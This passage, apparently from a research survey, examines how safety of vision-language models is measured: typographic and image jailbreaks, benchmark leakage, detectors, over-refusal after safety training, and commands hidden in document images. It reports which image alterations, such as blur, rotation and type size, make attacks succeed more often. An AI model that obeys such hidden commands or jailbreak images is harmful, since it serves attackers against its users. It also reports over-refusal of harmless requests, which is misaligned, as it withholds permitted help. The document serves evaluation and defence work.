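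The two families were also tested on different requests. The typographic requests came from RedTeam-2K, the same collection as the training queries, but the shuffled pictures came from MM-SafetyBench. The weaker protection against shuffling could therefore be partly due to the unfamiliar requests, not just the unfamiliar form. Shuffling pictures made from the RedTeam-2K requests would have separated the two effects. Zhou and colleagues say that results should be compared only within each attack.

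A third copy trained to refuse the same 500 queries as typed text would also have helped show how much of the protection against shuffled pictures came from training on images. Text-only training can reduce the success of image attacks, so some of that protection may have come from the extra refusal training.

Zhou and colleagues also report no over-refusal rates. A model that refused nearly every picture containing text would score very well on both typographic attacks and still be vulnerable to shuffled pictures, much like the two copies in the table. The harmless training samples make it less likely that a model learned this rule, but only a test with harmless text in images could rule it out. The researchers call the work a pilot on a single model, and it relied on an automatic judge. The results support the claim that protection depends on which attacks the training covers, but the percentages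 may not apply to larger models or to developers' full safety training.

### Safety training on unfamiliar tests

A model can also do well on a safety dataset by learning accidental features of its examples. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found this in LLaVA-1.5 models fine-tuned on VLGuard. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on test questions from VLGuard and SPA-VL, another safety dataset.

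| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success on VLGuard | 64.3% | 0.2% |
| Attack success on SPA-VL | 46.4% | 14.3% |
| Harmless VLGuard questions refused | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| Harmless SPA-VL questions refused | 14.7% | 68.7% |

Judged on VLGuard alone, the training seems almost completely successful, with little downside. On SPA-VL, one harmful request in seven still succeeded, and the model refused more than two thirds of the harmless questions. Testing on unfamiliar data can therefore reveal unnecessary refusals as well as missed attacks.

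Chen and colleagues traced the problem partly to the opening words of the typed questions. One word began more than 80 percent of VLGuard's harmless questions, and another appeared only in harmful ones. When they reworded harmful questions to open like the harmless ones, attack success against the trained model on VLGuard rose from 0.2 to 55.0 percent. They allowed three rewordings per question, and the untrained model's rate also rose, from 64.3 to 90.3 percent, so extra attempts may account for part of the increase. But rewordings that left out the common opening word remained ineffective against the trained model. Rewording each harmless question once to open like the harmful ones raised refusals from 4.5 to 91.8 percent.

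These changes affected the text, so they aren't direct evidence about image families, but they show that a model can get a near-perfect safety score by relying on a feature unrelated to harm. Rendered text could provide a similar shortcut if most training images with text came with refusals. The LLaVA model that became less safe when Zhou and colleagues mildly shuffled the pictures had also been trained on VLGuard.

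Chen and colleagues had more success with unlearning methods that don't give the model refusals to imitate. One lowered attack success on VLGuard to 1.3 percent, or 10.2 percent after the rewording. The model refused 18.1 percent of SPA-VL's harmless questions, only slightly more than before training. However, it gave irrelevant answers to 94 percent of VLGuard's harmful questions instead of refusing them. On SPA-VL, attacks succeeded 17.7 percent of the time, slightly more often than with ordinary fine-tuning.

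Results on newer models are more encouraging. Ma and colleagues trained adapters, small sets of added weights, for Qwen3.5 using only SPA-VL examples. They tested the 9-billion-parameter model on HADES, a set of jailbreaks built around specially made harmful pictures. The original model already gave safe responses 94.9 percent of the time. An adapter that was always on raised this to 100 percent, and one that switched on only when an answer seemed to be turning harmful raised it to 98.3 percent.

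The adapters weren't trained on HADES, so this is evidence that they protect against an unfamiliar attack. There was little room for improvement, though, and outsiders don't know whether Alibaba had already trained Qwen3.5 on similar pictures. The same adapters did less well on MSSBench, where the picture determines whether a request is safe. A model that answered every request would get 50 percent on this benchmark. Accuracy rose from 52.3 percent to 66.1 percent with the always-on adapter and to 56.9 percent with the selective one.

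The always-on adapter also lowered scores on XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them. Correct responses fell from 90.5 to 81.3 percent for the larger model and from 87.8 to 69.3 percent for the 2-billion-parameter model. The selective adapter left the larger model's XSTest score unchanged and barely affected its general abilities.

In Yousaf and colleagues' tests of LLaVA-CoT, safety training that lowered attack success more also tended to raise over-refusal more. At the extreme, training on VLGuard made the model refuse nearly all harmless inputs that looked sensitive. Training on MSR-Align, a set of safety examples with written reasoning, left attack success at 11.7 percent and over-refusal at 59.6 percent. Training on Think-in-Safety, a similar set, left them at 2.8 and 71.7 percent.

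This trade-off can change even when the training inputs stay the same. Yousaf and colleagues kept the inputs from Think-in-Safety but replaced a stronger model's answers with answers that LLaVA-CoT produced under guidance. Attack success fell to 1.7 percent and over-refusal fell to 55.9 percent, but the model still refused more than half of the harmless inputs. A low attack success rate on a held-out family is therefore good evidence of protection only if the model also answers harmless requests presented in the same form.

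### Detectors and other defences

Some developers leave the model unchanged and add a detector that flags suspicious inputs. Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless input. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on six attacks that none of them had trained on. Three of the detectors use a model's internal signals. GradSafe and HiddenDetect rely on hand-designed rules, while the paper's own detector learns what harmless inputs look like. The table gives their AUROC on LLaVA-1.6.

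| Attack | GradSafe | HiddenDetect | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowcharts | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Blended pictures | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Harmful pictures (HADES) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Requests encoded across image and text | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Optimised images | 0.53 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Optimised images and text | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GradSafe was almost perfect on encoded requests but nearly always rated the last attack as less suspicious than harmless inputs. HiddenDetect had the opposite weakness. A tester who tried only one of these attacks could have misjudged either detector.

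Training on labelled examples did not make detection reliable across different attacks. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), another paper on the same new detector, tested a version of GradSafe adapted on a labelled dataset of toxic chat. On LLaVA, this version of GradSafe scored 1.00 on encoded requests but 0.06 on optimised images and text.

In Liang and colleagues' detector, a simple classifier at each layer of the model estimates whether the input is harmful. These classifiers are trained on 100 pairs of harmless and openly harmful examples. A second network is trained to reproduce the pattern of their estimates for harmless inputs, and the detector flags a new input as an attack if the network reproduces its pattern poorly. AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 1.00 across three models and all six attacks, so a defence can work on attack families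 it was not trained on.

Unfamiliar harmless inputs can still trigger false alarms. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* set the detector's threshold for LLaVA at about 0.075, so that 90 percent of one small set of harmless inputs fell below it. The average score on a different harmless set was 0.107, which suggests that the detector would flag many of those inputs. Liang and colleagues set a much higher threshold, 0.253, using held-back inputs from that second set. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

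Two other studies also found large differences between attacks. In *SelfGuard* (2026), HiddenDetect's AUROC was 0.95 on HADES but only 0.66 on a test that pairs images and text that are harmless separately but harmful together. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) tested defences on Qwen2.5-VL. Two of them cut the success rate of an attack with optimised images from 97.5 percent to about 22 and 13 percent, but some text-only attacks still succeeded 46 to 58 percent of the time. A third defence gave moderate protection against text attacks but failed to contain the visual ones. The paper's own method kept the attack success rate below 15 percent in every category.

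Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) report in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* that their defence transfers to unseen attacks. It removes patterns associated with harmful inputs from a model's internal vectors. On two open models, it cut the success rate of optimised images from 50–75 percent to 2–17 percent. But Fu and colleagues found those patterns using examples that included FigStep pictures and optimised images from earlier work, so they tested the defence on new images from a family of attacks already used to build it.

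### Reporting seen and unseen families separately

The lettering experiment shows that the choice of attacks can determine which model looks safer. Attacks with plain lettering succeed 2 percent of the time against the copy trained on plain lettering and 8 percent of the time against the other copy. With varied lettering, the rates are 26 and 4 percent. Averaged over all three attacks, the rates are 20 and 14 percent, but about 30 percent of the requests with shuffled pictures still succeed against each copy, which can't be seen from the averages.

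A benchmark should therefore report attack success separately for attack families that were in the safety training and those that were not. Results on the first group show whether the training worked as intended, and results on the second give some idea of how the model would handle a new attack. Each result also needs a specific description of what the training covered. "Trained on typographic attacks" would be too broad, since it describes both the copy that scored 26 percent on varied lettering and the copy that scored 4 percent.

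Developers can make this separation because they know their own data. They can also repeat the training, leaving out a different attack family each time, to check that the result doesn't depend on one unusually easy or hard attack. A family no longer counts as held out if developers used it to choose a threshold or which model version to release.

Outsiders often can't tell which attack families a model has seen in training. The training data for SafeWork-R1, a 72-billion-parameter safety-trained model, are not public, so Ma and colleagues listed its scores for reference but said that a controlled comparison was impossible.

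An attack invented after a model's release can't have been in its training, but the developer may have trained the model against a similar one. If the training data are unknown, testers should report that they don't know whether the model was trained against a given family of attacks. A low success rate for such a family shows that the model resists the attack tested, but it is weak evidence about how the model handles other kinds.

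## Whether a benchmark tests the image or only the text beside it

A benchmark can send a picture with every request and still measure only how a model handles typed text. This happens when the text reveals the harm the image was supposed to carry, a problem called leakage. Some tests described earlier have leakage. Zhou and colleagues' refusal test included the full harmful question as text with each shuffled picture, and Text2VLM left harmful concepts in the typed part of a quarter of the requests that people checked.

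VLSBench, a 2025 benchmark built to avoid leakage, defines it by comparing two verdicts. J(T, I) is a judge's verdict on a text T and an image I together, and J(T) is its verdict on the text alone. An unsafe pair leaks if

J(T, I) = J(T)

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the mild example of asking how to serve a dish, which is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food and unsafe if the food is spoiled. Suppose a user sends a photograph of spoiled chicken and types "How should I serve this spoiled chicken?" The text leaks what the photograph shows, so a judge can call the pair unsafe without seeing the photograph. If the user types "How should I serve this chicken?", the text alone is harmless, and the model has to notice from the photograph that the chicken is spoiled.

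### The test on four benchmarks

VLSBench used a judge to assess four existing image benchmarks with and without their images. Removing the images changed the share of requests judged harmful by only 0.40, 0.36, 0.91 and 0.27 percentage points. This suggests that a model could have recognised nearly all of the harm from the typed text.

The definition applies to each pair, but the figures are differences between totals. If removing the image changed 5 percent of the verdicts from harmful to harmless and another 5 percent from harmless to harmful, the total would not change. The number of changed verdicts would be a more direct measure.

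The VLSBench researchers also compared safety fine-tuning on text alone with fine-tuning on images and text together. On the four existing benchmarks, the two worked about equally well. On VLSBench's 2,241 pairs, where the text is meant to reveal nothing about the harmful content in the image, training with images worked better. The success of textual unlearning against image attacks may therefore be partly due to leakage in the tests.

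The comparison doesn't prove that training with images taught the models to recognise harmful combinations. VLSBench contains only unsafe pairs, so a model could also score better on it by refusing too many requests, including safe ones.

### FigStep and the judge's eyesight

One of the four results, the one for FigStep, may not measure the attack itself. FigStep's 500 questions, known as SafeBench, exist both as typed questions and as images with neutral text beside them. The second form is the actual attack, and its typed text gives a judge no reason to call the request harmful. If the judge can read the image, removing it should therefore change the share judged harmful by tens of percentage points. A change of less than one point suggests that the judge scored the original typed questions. If so, the result shows that SafeBench's questions are harmful when typed, as Gong and colleagues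 wrote them to be, but not that the text beside the image in the FigStep attack reveals the harmful request.

The judge may instead have received the attack images but been unable to read them or recognise the harm. Its verdict would then be the same with and without the image, so every pair would satisfy the definition.

Even strong models can fail as judges in this way. In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to classify the pairs in several benchmarks as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's o1 recognised only 19.1 percent of VLSBench's pairs as unsafe. If o1 were the judge and also called the text of the remaining pairs harmless, 80.9 percent of VLSBench would count as leaking, even though its text reveals nothing.

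A stricter definition would count a pair as leaking only if the judge calls the text alone harmful. Testers should also try the judge on pairs that people can recognise as unsafe only when they see the image. If it fails to flag most of them, its verdicts are weak evidence about leakage.

### Three places for the harm

Even with a perfect judge, this test would not show what kind of image attack a benchmark contains. The harm can be in the typed text, in words inside the image, or only in the combination of harmless text and a picture.

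| | Typed text | Words in the image | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the text alone | Harmful | Harmless | Harmless |
| Verdict on the image alone | Usually harmless | Harmful | Harmless |
| The chicken example | The user types that the chicken is spoiled | The same question appears in the image, with neutral typed text | The photograph shows that the chicken is spoiled, and the user asks how to serve it |
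| What the model has to do | Recognise a harmful typed request | Read the words and treat them as a request | Work out what the request means in this scene |

Removing the image separates the first case from the other two. To separate the second from the third, a tester also has to remove the typed text. FigStep has no leakage in its attack form, but a program that extracts the words from the image and passes them to a text filter could still catch it. The same program would find nothing in the photograph of the chicken. (A picture can also be harmful by itself without containing any words. This is closest to the second case, but it tests recognition instead of reading.)

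Several recent benchmarks separate these cases. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) has separate categories for unsafe text, unsafe images, both together, and harmless parts that become harmful in combination. *UniSAFE* (2026) has one task for typographic images and another for requests split between image and text. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) classes FigStep as harmless text with an unsafe image, and puts SIUO, a benchmark of harmful combinations, in a separate category.

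The third case is the hardest for models to recognise. Palaskar and colleagues at Apple had three people label each of 8,187 image-text pairs, rating the image, the text and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. When all three labels were unsafe, models classified about 90 percent of the pairs correctly. When the image and the text were each safe but the combination was unsafe, they classified only about 20 to 55 percent correctly. In 34 percent of the errors on combinations, the model had classified both the image and the text correctly but failed to put them together.

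*MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) contains 400 prompts that are harmful only when the text and image are combined. In one, the user asks about taking "this" on a plane and attaches a photograph of a gun. Deleting the photograph leaves a harmless question, which shows that the text doesn't leak the harmful content. Each prompt also has a matched text version that names the object, so a tester can see how the model responds when the full request is in words.

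The researchers tested ten models from 2024 and labelled the answers by hand. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 1.0 percent of the prompts, both with images and as text. MiniCPM-V 2.6, an open model, gave unsafe answers to 7.3 percent with images and 2.5 percent as text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no unsafe answers with images, and the least safe open model reached 14.0 percent.

Palaskar and colleagues' classification test included MSTS and two other benchmarks. The table shows the share of pairs that some of the models correctly called unsafe.

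| Model | MM-SafetyBench | VLSBench | MSTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.9% | 68.5% | 93.3% |
| o1 | 49.1% | 19.1% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.4% | 56.9% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5 | 54.4% | 42.4% | 89.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3% | 47.9% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.5% | 33.7% | 69.8% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 beats o1 by 23 points on MM-SafetyBench but trails it by 24 points on MSTS, so a score on one can't substitute for a score on the other. VLSBench and MSTS both contain harmful combinations of image and text, yet GPT-5 recognised more than twice as many on MSTS as on VLSBench. Röttger and colleagues deliberately kept the MSTS prompts simple and unambiguous, which probably explains part of the gap. Some VLSBench pairs may also be borderline, and this comparison counted borderline pairs as safe.

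Researchers disagree on how to classify MM-SafetyBench. Röttger and colleagues list it among benchmarks whose text is unsafe by itself, while Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CSR-Bench*, list it among those that require a model to understand image and text together.

### What later benchmarks do about leakage

Liu and colleagues had people check every image-text pair in their benchmark, CSR-Bench, for leakage. Only 1,087 of its 7,405 pairs test safety, and 296 test over-refusal. Most of the rest test whether misleading text makes a model misdescribe a picture. For the safety and over-refusal pairs, a Gemini model merged the image and question into one sentence as the matched text version. The 16 models they tested often did worse with the image than with the sentence. But the sentence also states the connection that the model would otherwise have to find, so the gap reflects both weaker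 refusal and weaker understanding of the image.

Checking pairs one at a time can miss a pattern that runs through the whole benchmark. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues took 198 photographs, each with one harmless and one harmful request, so knowing the photograph doesn't help to tell the two requests apart. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, to rank the harmful requests above the harmless ones. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe given both the photograph and the request reached an AUROC of 0.939, where 0.5 is guessing. With a plain grey image in place of the photograph, the figure was 0.965.

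The harmful and harmless requests differed in their phrasing, not only in a few alarming words. On the 133 pairs that contained none of 80 listed hazard words, the probe with the grey image still reached 0.976. A list of forbidden words would therefore not have removed the leakage.

*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) reports a similar problem in HoliSafe, which also pairs one image with a safe and an unsafe request. Without the images, the best of 14 open models reached an AUROC of 0.914, and the median was 0.831. Seven ranked the requests better without the image than with it.

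#### The same request with two pictures

A benchmark can prevent text leakage by pairing the same request with a safe and an unsafe picture, so the text can't reveal which case is dangerous. In the chat part of MSSBench, for example, a user asks for the best camera settings to photograph moving trains. One picture shows a rail yard from above, and the other was taken from the track.

But Barrios and Barrios found that they could label 82.3 percent of the 1,200 cases correctly from image size alone, by calling an image unsafe if its longest side exceeded 640 pixels. The safe pictures came from COCO, a standard photograph collection, and the unsafe ones from the web, where images were often larger. The researchers therefore selected 88 pairs with images of matching size and tested seven commercial models on both the original cases and these pairs. The results for three of the models and for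 the size rule are below.

| | All 1,200 cases | 88 size-matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.4% | 92.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2% | 71.0% |
| Image-size rule | 82.3% | 50.0% |

The models did about as well on the matched pairs, so they had probably not been relying on image size. But six of the seven models scored no higher on the full benchmark than a rule that ignores what the pictures show, so a benchmark score of 80 percent is weak evidence that a model understands dangerous scenes.

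A model can also label a scene correctly and still give an unsafe answer. Barrios and Barrios had two small open models answer the requests in 150 of the pairs without any instruction about safety. When asked to rate the scenes, both models gave the dangerous one a higher risk score in at least 92 percent of pairs. Yet Qwen3.5-2B included a warning in 55 percent of its answers about dangerous scenes and 45 percent of those about safe ones. LFM2.5-VL-3B warned in about a quarter of both. In the train example, both models explained shutter speeds without mentioning the track. Classification tests such as Palaskar and colleagues' may therefore overstate how safely models answer users.

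#### Crossing pictures with requests

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues removed both shortcuts by combining two pictures with two requests. In the food example, the pictures would show fresh and spoiled food, and the requests would be to describe the dish and to explain how to serve it. Of the four combinations, only serving the spoiled food is unsafe. A rule based only on the text can't distinguish the two serving requests, and one based only on the picture can't distinguish the two requests about spoiled food. Either rule can rank the unsafe combination first in at most half of the groups of four.

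A rule of this kind can still get a fairly high AUROC. Within a group, a text-only rule ranks the unsafe combination above both requests for a description and ties with the other serving request. Counting a tie as half, its score is

(1 + 1 + ½) / 3 = 5/6, or about 0.83.

A model that ignores the images could therefore reach an AUROC of 0.8 on such a test. The share of groups in which the unsafe combination ranks first is a clearer measure, because a model that ignores either the image or the text can reach at most 50 percent.

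The researchers built 600 such groups from MSSBench. A probe on Qwen3-VL-8B's internal vectors ranked the unsafe combination first in 95.8 percent of them, so the vectors contain the information needed to recognise these combinations. But a probe that received separate vectors for the picture and the text reached 93.0 percent, so most of the result doesn't depend on the model combining the two. The researchers did not test whether the model would refuse the unsafe requests. All the requests for descriptions also came from eight templates, whose wording may have made them easier to recognise.

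#### Harmful help inferred from a scene

In *Reading Scene States*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on their SceneSafetyBench, which pairs pictures of a situation with questions that don't state the harmful aim. A model has to infer from the scene what help would be useful. The attack success rate was 54.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, 66.7 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 45.6 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. It ranged from 45.6 to 72.3 percent across five open models.

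The benchmark has 375 pairs but only 75 different tasks, because each picture appears in its original form and in four artistic styles. Averaged over the eight models, the success rate was 61.5 percent for the originals and between 57.0 and 61.7 percent for the artistic styles. The styles therefore added little to the attack. They made it less effective against GPT-5.6 Luna, where the success rate fell from 64.0 percent for the originals to between 50.7 and 53.3 percent.

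These rates are far above the 0 to 1 percent that Röttger and colleagues found for commercial models, although both benchmarks are about harm that arises from combining text and image. The requests differ, since MSTS users either ask whether they should do something unsafe or say they are going to do it, and a model can simply advise against it. The scoring also differs. Röttger and colleagues had people label the answers and counted one as unsafe only if it clearly supported the unsafe act. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and counted an answer as a success if it scored at least 3 out of 10 for harmfulness and at least 3 out of 5 for both detail and relevance to the hidden aim, so a fairly mild answer could pass.

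SceneSafetyBench's main results also lack rates for the same questions without their pictures, which would show whether the wording hints at the aim. They also omit rates for the same questions with harmless scenes, which would show how often the judge counts ordinary helpful answers as harmful.

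## Telling a refusal from a failure to read

A low attack success rate on image requests can mean that a model refuses harmful requests or that it can't read them. Suppose two models each fulfil 12 of 100 harmful requests in images, an attack success rate of 12 percent. The first reads 20 of the images correctly and refuses 8 of those requests, or 40 percent. The second reads 96 correctly and refuses 84, or 88 percent.

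If the first model's developer improved its reading to match the second's and left its refusal behaviour unchanged, the model would fulfil about 58 of the 100 requests. A model that reads images poorly can therefore look safe and become more dangerous after an ordinary upgrade to its reading.

The attack success rate counts both refusals and failures to read as failed attacks, while the formula for distorted images treats them as separate factors. When Zhou and colleagues classified failed typographic attacks on Qwen2.5-VL, 76.3 percent of the answers were refusals. The other 23.7 percent neither refused nor gave the harmful help, and some only described the text in the image. Azulay and colleagues' judges had a separate category for misunderstanding, which makes it possible to distinguish refusals from failures to read.

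### Cisco's test of type size and distortion

In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Cisco researchers Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) tested how the appearance of lettering affects typographic attacks. They took 1,000 prompts from SALAD-Bench, a public collection in which harmful requests already include text jailbreak techniques. They sent each prompt as text and as an image of black lettering on a white background, in twelve type sizes. At one readable size, they also tried blur, rotation, noise and changes in colour and contrast. They used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

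They define the modality gap as

modality gap = attack success rate for images − attack success rate for text

A negative gap means that the attack works better as typed text. The table gives the gap at the readable size, in percentage points.

| Model | Typed text | Image, readable size | Modality gap | Image, smallest type | Image, heavy blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% | −27.9 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
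| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 16.4% | −30.2 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 73.8% | −11.2 | 15.0% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% | −0.7 | 23.9% | 25.2% |

GPT-4o and Claude complied far less often with the images than with the typed prompts. Mistral and Qwen3-VL were nearly as vulnerable to images as to text, although Mistral's 11-point gap is too large to be due to chance with 1,000 prompts.

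All four models look much safer with the smallest type. Mistral's rate was 15.0 percent at that size and 67.9 percent at the next size up, though its safety training was the same. Beyond the first few sizes, larger letters made little difference to any model. In a summary for practitioners, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues describe type size as a readability threshold.

For GPT-4o and Claude, the success rates levelled off well below those for typed text, which suggests that poor legibility isn't the main reason for their remaining gaps. But the researchers did not test reading separately, so they inferred the threshold from the success rates.

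Almost 60 percent of GPT-4o's gap comes from 229 prompts whose jailbreak technique was a string of characters that a computer search had found to weaken refusals when typed. These prompts succeeded 76.4 percent of the time as text and 4.9 percent as images. The strings exploit the way a model processes typed tokens, so they could fail in an image even if the model read every character. On 582 prompts with jailbreaks in ordinary language, GPT-4o's rates were 10.1 percent for text and 2.2 percent for images. Claude's gap depends less on the computed strings, since its rates on the same 582 prompts were 42.8 percent for text and 21.0 percent for images.

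The researchers used GPT-4o, Claude and Mistral through Microsoft's Azure service with guardrails (filters that a provider adds around a model) switched off, so the results apply to the models and not the products most people use. A filter that checks only typed text would lower the text rate but not the image rate, which could turn a negative gap into a positive one.

The judge also counted any useful information as a success, even when the answer came with warnings, so a stricter standard would probably have given lower rates. Small differences between conditions mean little, because the paper gives two sets of results for the same readable size, and Qwen3-VL's rate is 48.2 percent in one and 43.4 percent in the other.

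#### Embedding distance

Balakrishnan and colleagues also looked for a cheap way to predict which images would work. An embedding model converts texts and images into vectors that can be compared with each other. The researchers scaled each vector to a length of 1 and measured the distance between an image and the text it contained:

d = ‖v(image) − v(text)‖

The distance is 0 when the two vectors are identical and grows as their directions diverge. Across the twelve type sizes, the correlation between average distance and attack success ranged from −0.71 to −0.93, depending on the embedding model and the model under attack. Attacks therefore tended to succeed more often when the images were closer to their text. Across the ten conditions in the distortion test, the correlations ranged from −0.63 to −0.99, and the weakest was not statistically significant.

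These correlations compare averages for ten or twelve conditions, so they don't show how well the distance predicts the result for a single prompt. They also hide the threshold between the two smallest type sizes, where Mistral's success rate rose by 53 points while the distance in one embedding model fell by only 2 percent. From the third size to the largest, the distance fell by another 9 percent and the success rate rose by one point.

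The distance is probably a better indicator of whether a model can read an image than of whether it will refuse. The type of prompt with the smallest average distance never succeeded against GPT-4o in image form, while a type with a greater distance succeeded 38.4 percent of the time.

### Restored legibility and weakened refusal

In a follow-up, *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) altered hard-to-read images to make the attacks succeed more often, and classified the failures as refusals, failures to read the text, or other errors. They used 50 prompts for each kind of degraded image. Each prompt had succeeded against both GPT-4o and Claude as text but failed against both in the degraded image, so the attack success rate for both models started at zero.

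With the smallest type, GPT-4o could not read 35 of the original images and refused 10 requests. After the alteration, the number it could not read fell to 10, but it refused 28, and one attack succeeded. The success rate rose only from 0 to 2 percent, but the main reason attacks failed changed from illegibility to refusal.

Claude responded differently to heavily blurred images. Its empty answers fell from 39 to 14, and 14 of the 50 attacks succeeded. The blur had hidden requests that Claude fulfilled once it could read them.

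Claude refused 27 of the requests in rotated images before the alteration, so it could evidently read many of them. After the alteration, it refused 19 and fulfilled 11. Cisco considers this the more worrying pattern because the altered image weakened the refusal itself. Among answers that either refused or complied, Claude refused 19 of 30 with the altered rotated images, while GPT-4o refused 28 of 29 with the smallest type.

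The selection of prompts probably exaggerates these gains. The researchers kept only images that had failed, and some of these might have succeeded on a second try without any alteration. Retesting the unaltered images would have shown how many.

The alterations also lowered the attack success rate against Mistral in three of the five settings, and in one of these its refusals rose from 1 to 7. Making an image more legible can therefore help a model refuse. In *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, Song, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal in several models. Attack success was near zero when the text was unreadable, highest when it was degraded but legible, and lower again when it was clear.

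### Commands that models read but do not follow

Testers can also measure reading directly. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for commands hidden in documents. They gave each document to the models both as text and as page images. The commands were either to add a marker to the answer or to replace the answer with a fixed phrase.

For 90 documents, the researchers asked three models to transcribe the command. In a separate run, they asked the same models an ordinary question about each document and checked whether the models obeyed the command. The table shows the results for page images.

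| Model | Add a marker: transcribed | Add a marker: obeyed | Replace the answer: transcribed | Replace the answer: obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.9% | 0.0% | 75.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 51.8% | 0.0% | 36.6% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 91.1% | 37.8% | 95.6% | 0.0% |

Gemini transcribed nearly all the replacement commands and obeyed none of them, so poor reading can't explain why it resisted them. Qwen3-VL read most commands of both kinds but obeyed only the replacement commands. A test with only the other kind would have made it look completely safe.

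Another experiment changed only the user's instructions. When the user permitted the model to carry out the document's command, Gemini's compliance rate rose to 100 percent for both text and images. Its low rates without permission must therefore have come largely from refusal.

Legibility still had an effect. Larger type and higher resolution each raised the rate at which Qwen3-VL obeyed replacement commands by more than 25 percentage points. At the coarsest setting, the model also answered ordinary questions less accurately, so some of the protection came with a loss of usefulness.

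A model can score low on the transcription test even if it can read the text. When Qwen3-VL received the documents as text, it transcribed only 1 of the 90 replacement commands because it obeyed the other 89. The same problem could arise in a jailbreak test if a model refused to copy out a harmful request.

### The effect of repeated attempts

If each try has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. The same calculation gave the earlier figure of 64 percent for twenty tries at 5 percent. For a benchmark with an average single-attempt success rate of 10 percent, 41 percent is the highest expected result over five tries. The actual figure is lower if some requests are easier than others. If half the requests have a 20 percent chance of success and the rest have none, the average is still 10 percent, but five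 tries raise it only to 34 percent. If a tenth of the requests always succeed and the others never do, further tries leave the rate at 10 percent.

Chouldechova and colleagues showed why this spread matters by sending unchanged typed requests to two Llama 2 models. Making the models' output more random mostly left the single-attempt success rate at about 20 percent, but it raised the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts, because many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. With very random output and 50 attempts per request, 83 percent of the unchanged requests succeeded at least once against one of the models. In an earlier comparison that used a different judge, most of the specialised jailbreaks had success rates below 60 percent on that model.

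Extra attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, one text attack led another by 32 percentage points under the original settings but trailed it by 50 points after the researchers limited both to five answers per request. They also changed how the first attack searched for a wording, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

Images add another source of variation, since a model that misreads one version of an attack may read another correctly. Liu and colleagues tried up to eight differently worded commands for each document. Qwen3-VL added the requested marker 37 percentage points less often for images than for text with one command, but only 3 points less often with eight. GPT-5-nano's rates stayed significantly lower for images at every number of tries.

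### How judges count misunderstanding

Misunderstanding can also raise the attack success rate if the judge mistakes a confused answer for compliance. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested an attack that translated typed requests into less widely used languages. The attack succeeded 96.0 percent of the time when the judge looked only for refusal phrases, 62.7 percent when a trained classifier judged the answers, and 2.7 percent when a language model graded how specific and convincing they were. The researchers then read 50 answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The model had mistaken the task for translation, and the search for refusal phrases counted these answers as successes.

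Keyword scoring can count accurate reading of an image as a safety failure. *VisualLeakBench* (2026) has models transcribe images that contain harmful instructions. If an answer has no refusal phrase, the scoring program checks it for harmful keywords. Under this rule, a model that copies the words accurately could fail, while one that can't read them would pass.

The order of the checks also affects the measured leak rate. In a separate test with private information in images, Claude 4 Sonnet sometimes disclosed the information and then added a warning. The program looked for the private information first, which gave a leak rate of 74.4 percent, but the rate would have been about 28 percent if it had looked for refusal language first.

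More sophisticated judges also make mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with 6,642 human labels of answers from text models. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than chance. But the set was unusually hard, because another automatic judge had already flagged every answer in it as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. The result therefore doesn't mean that judges do this badly on ordinary answers.

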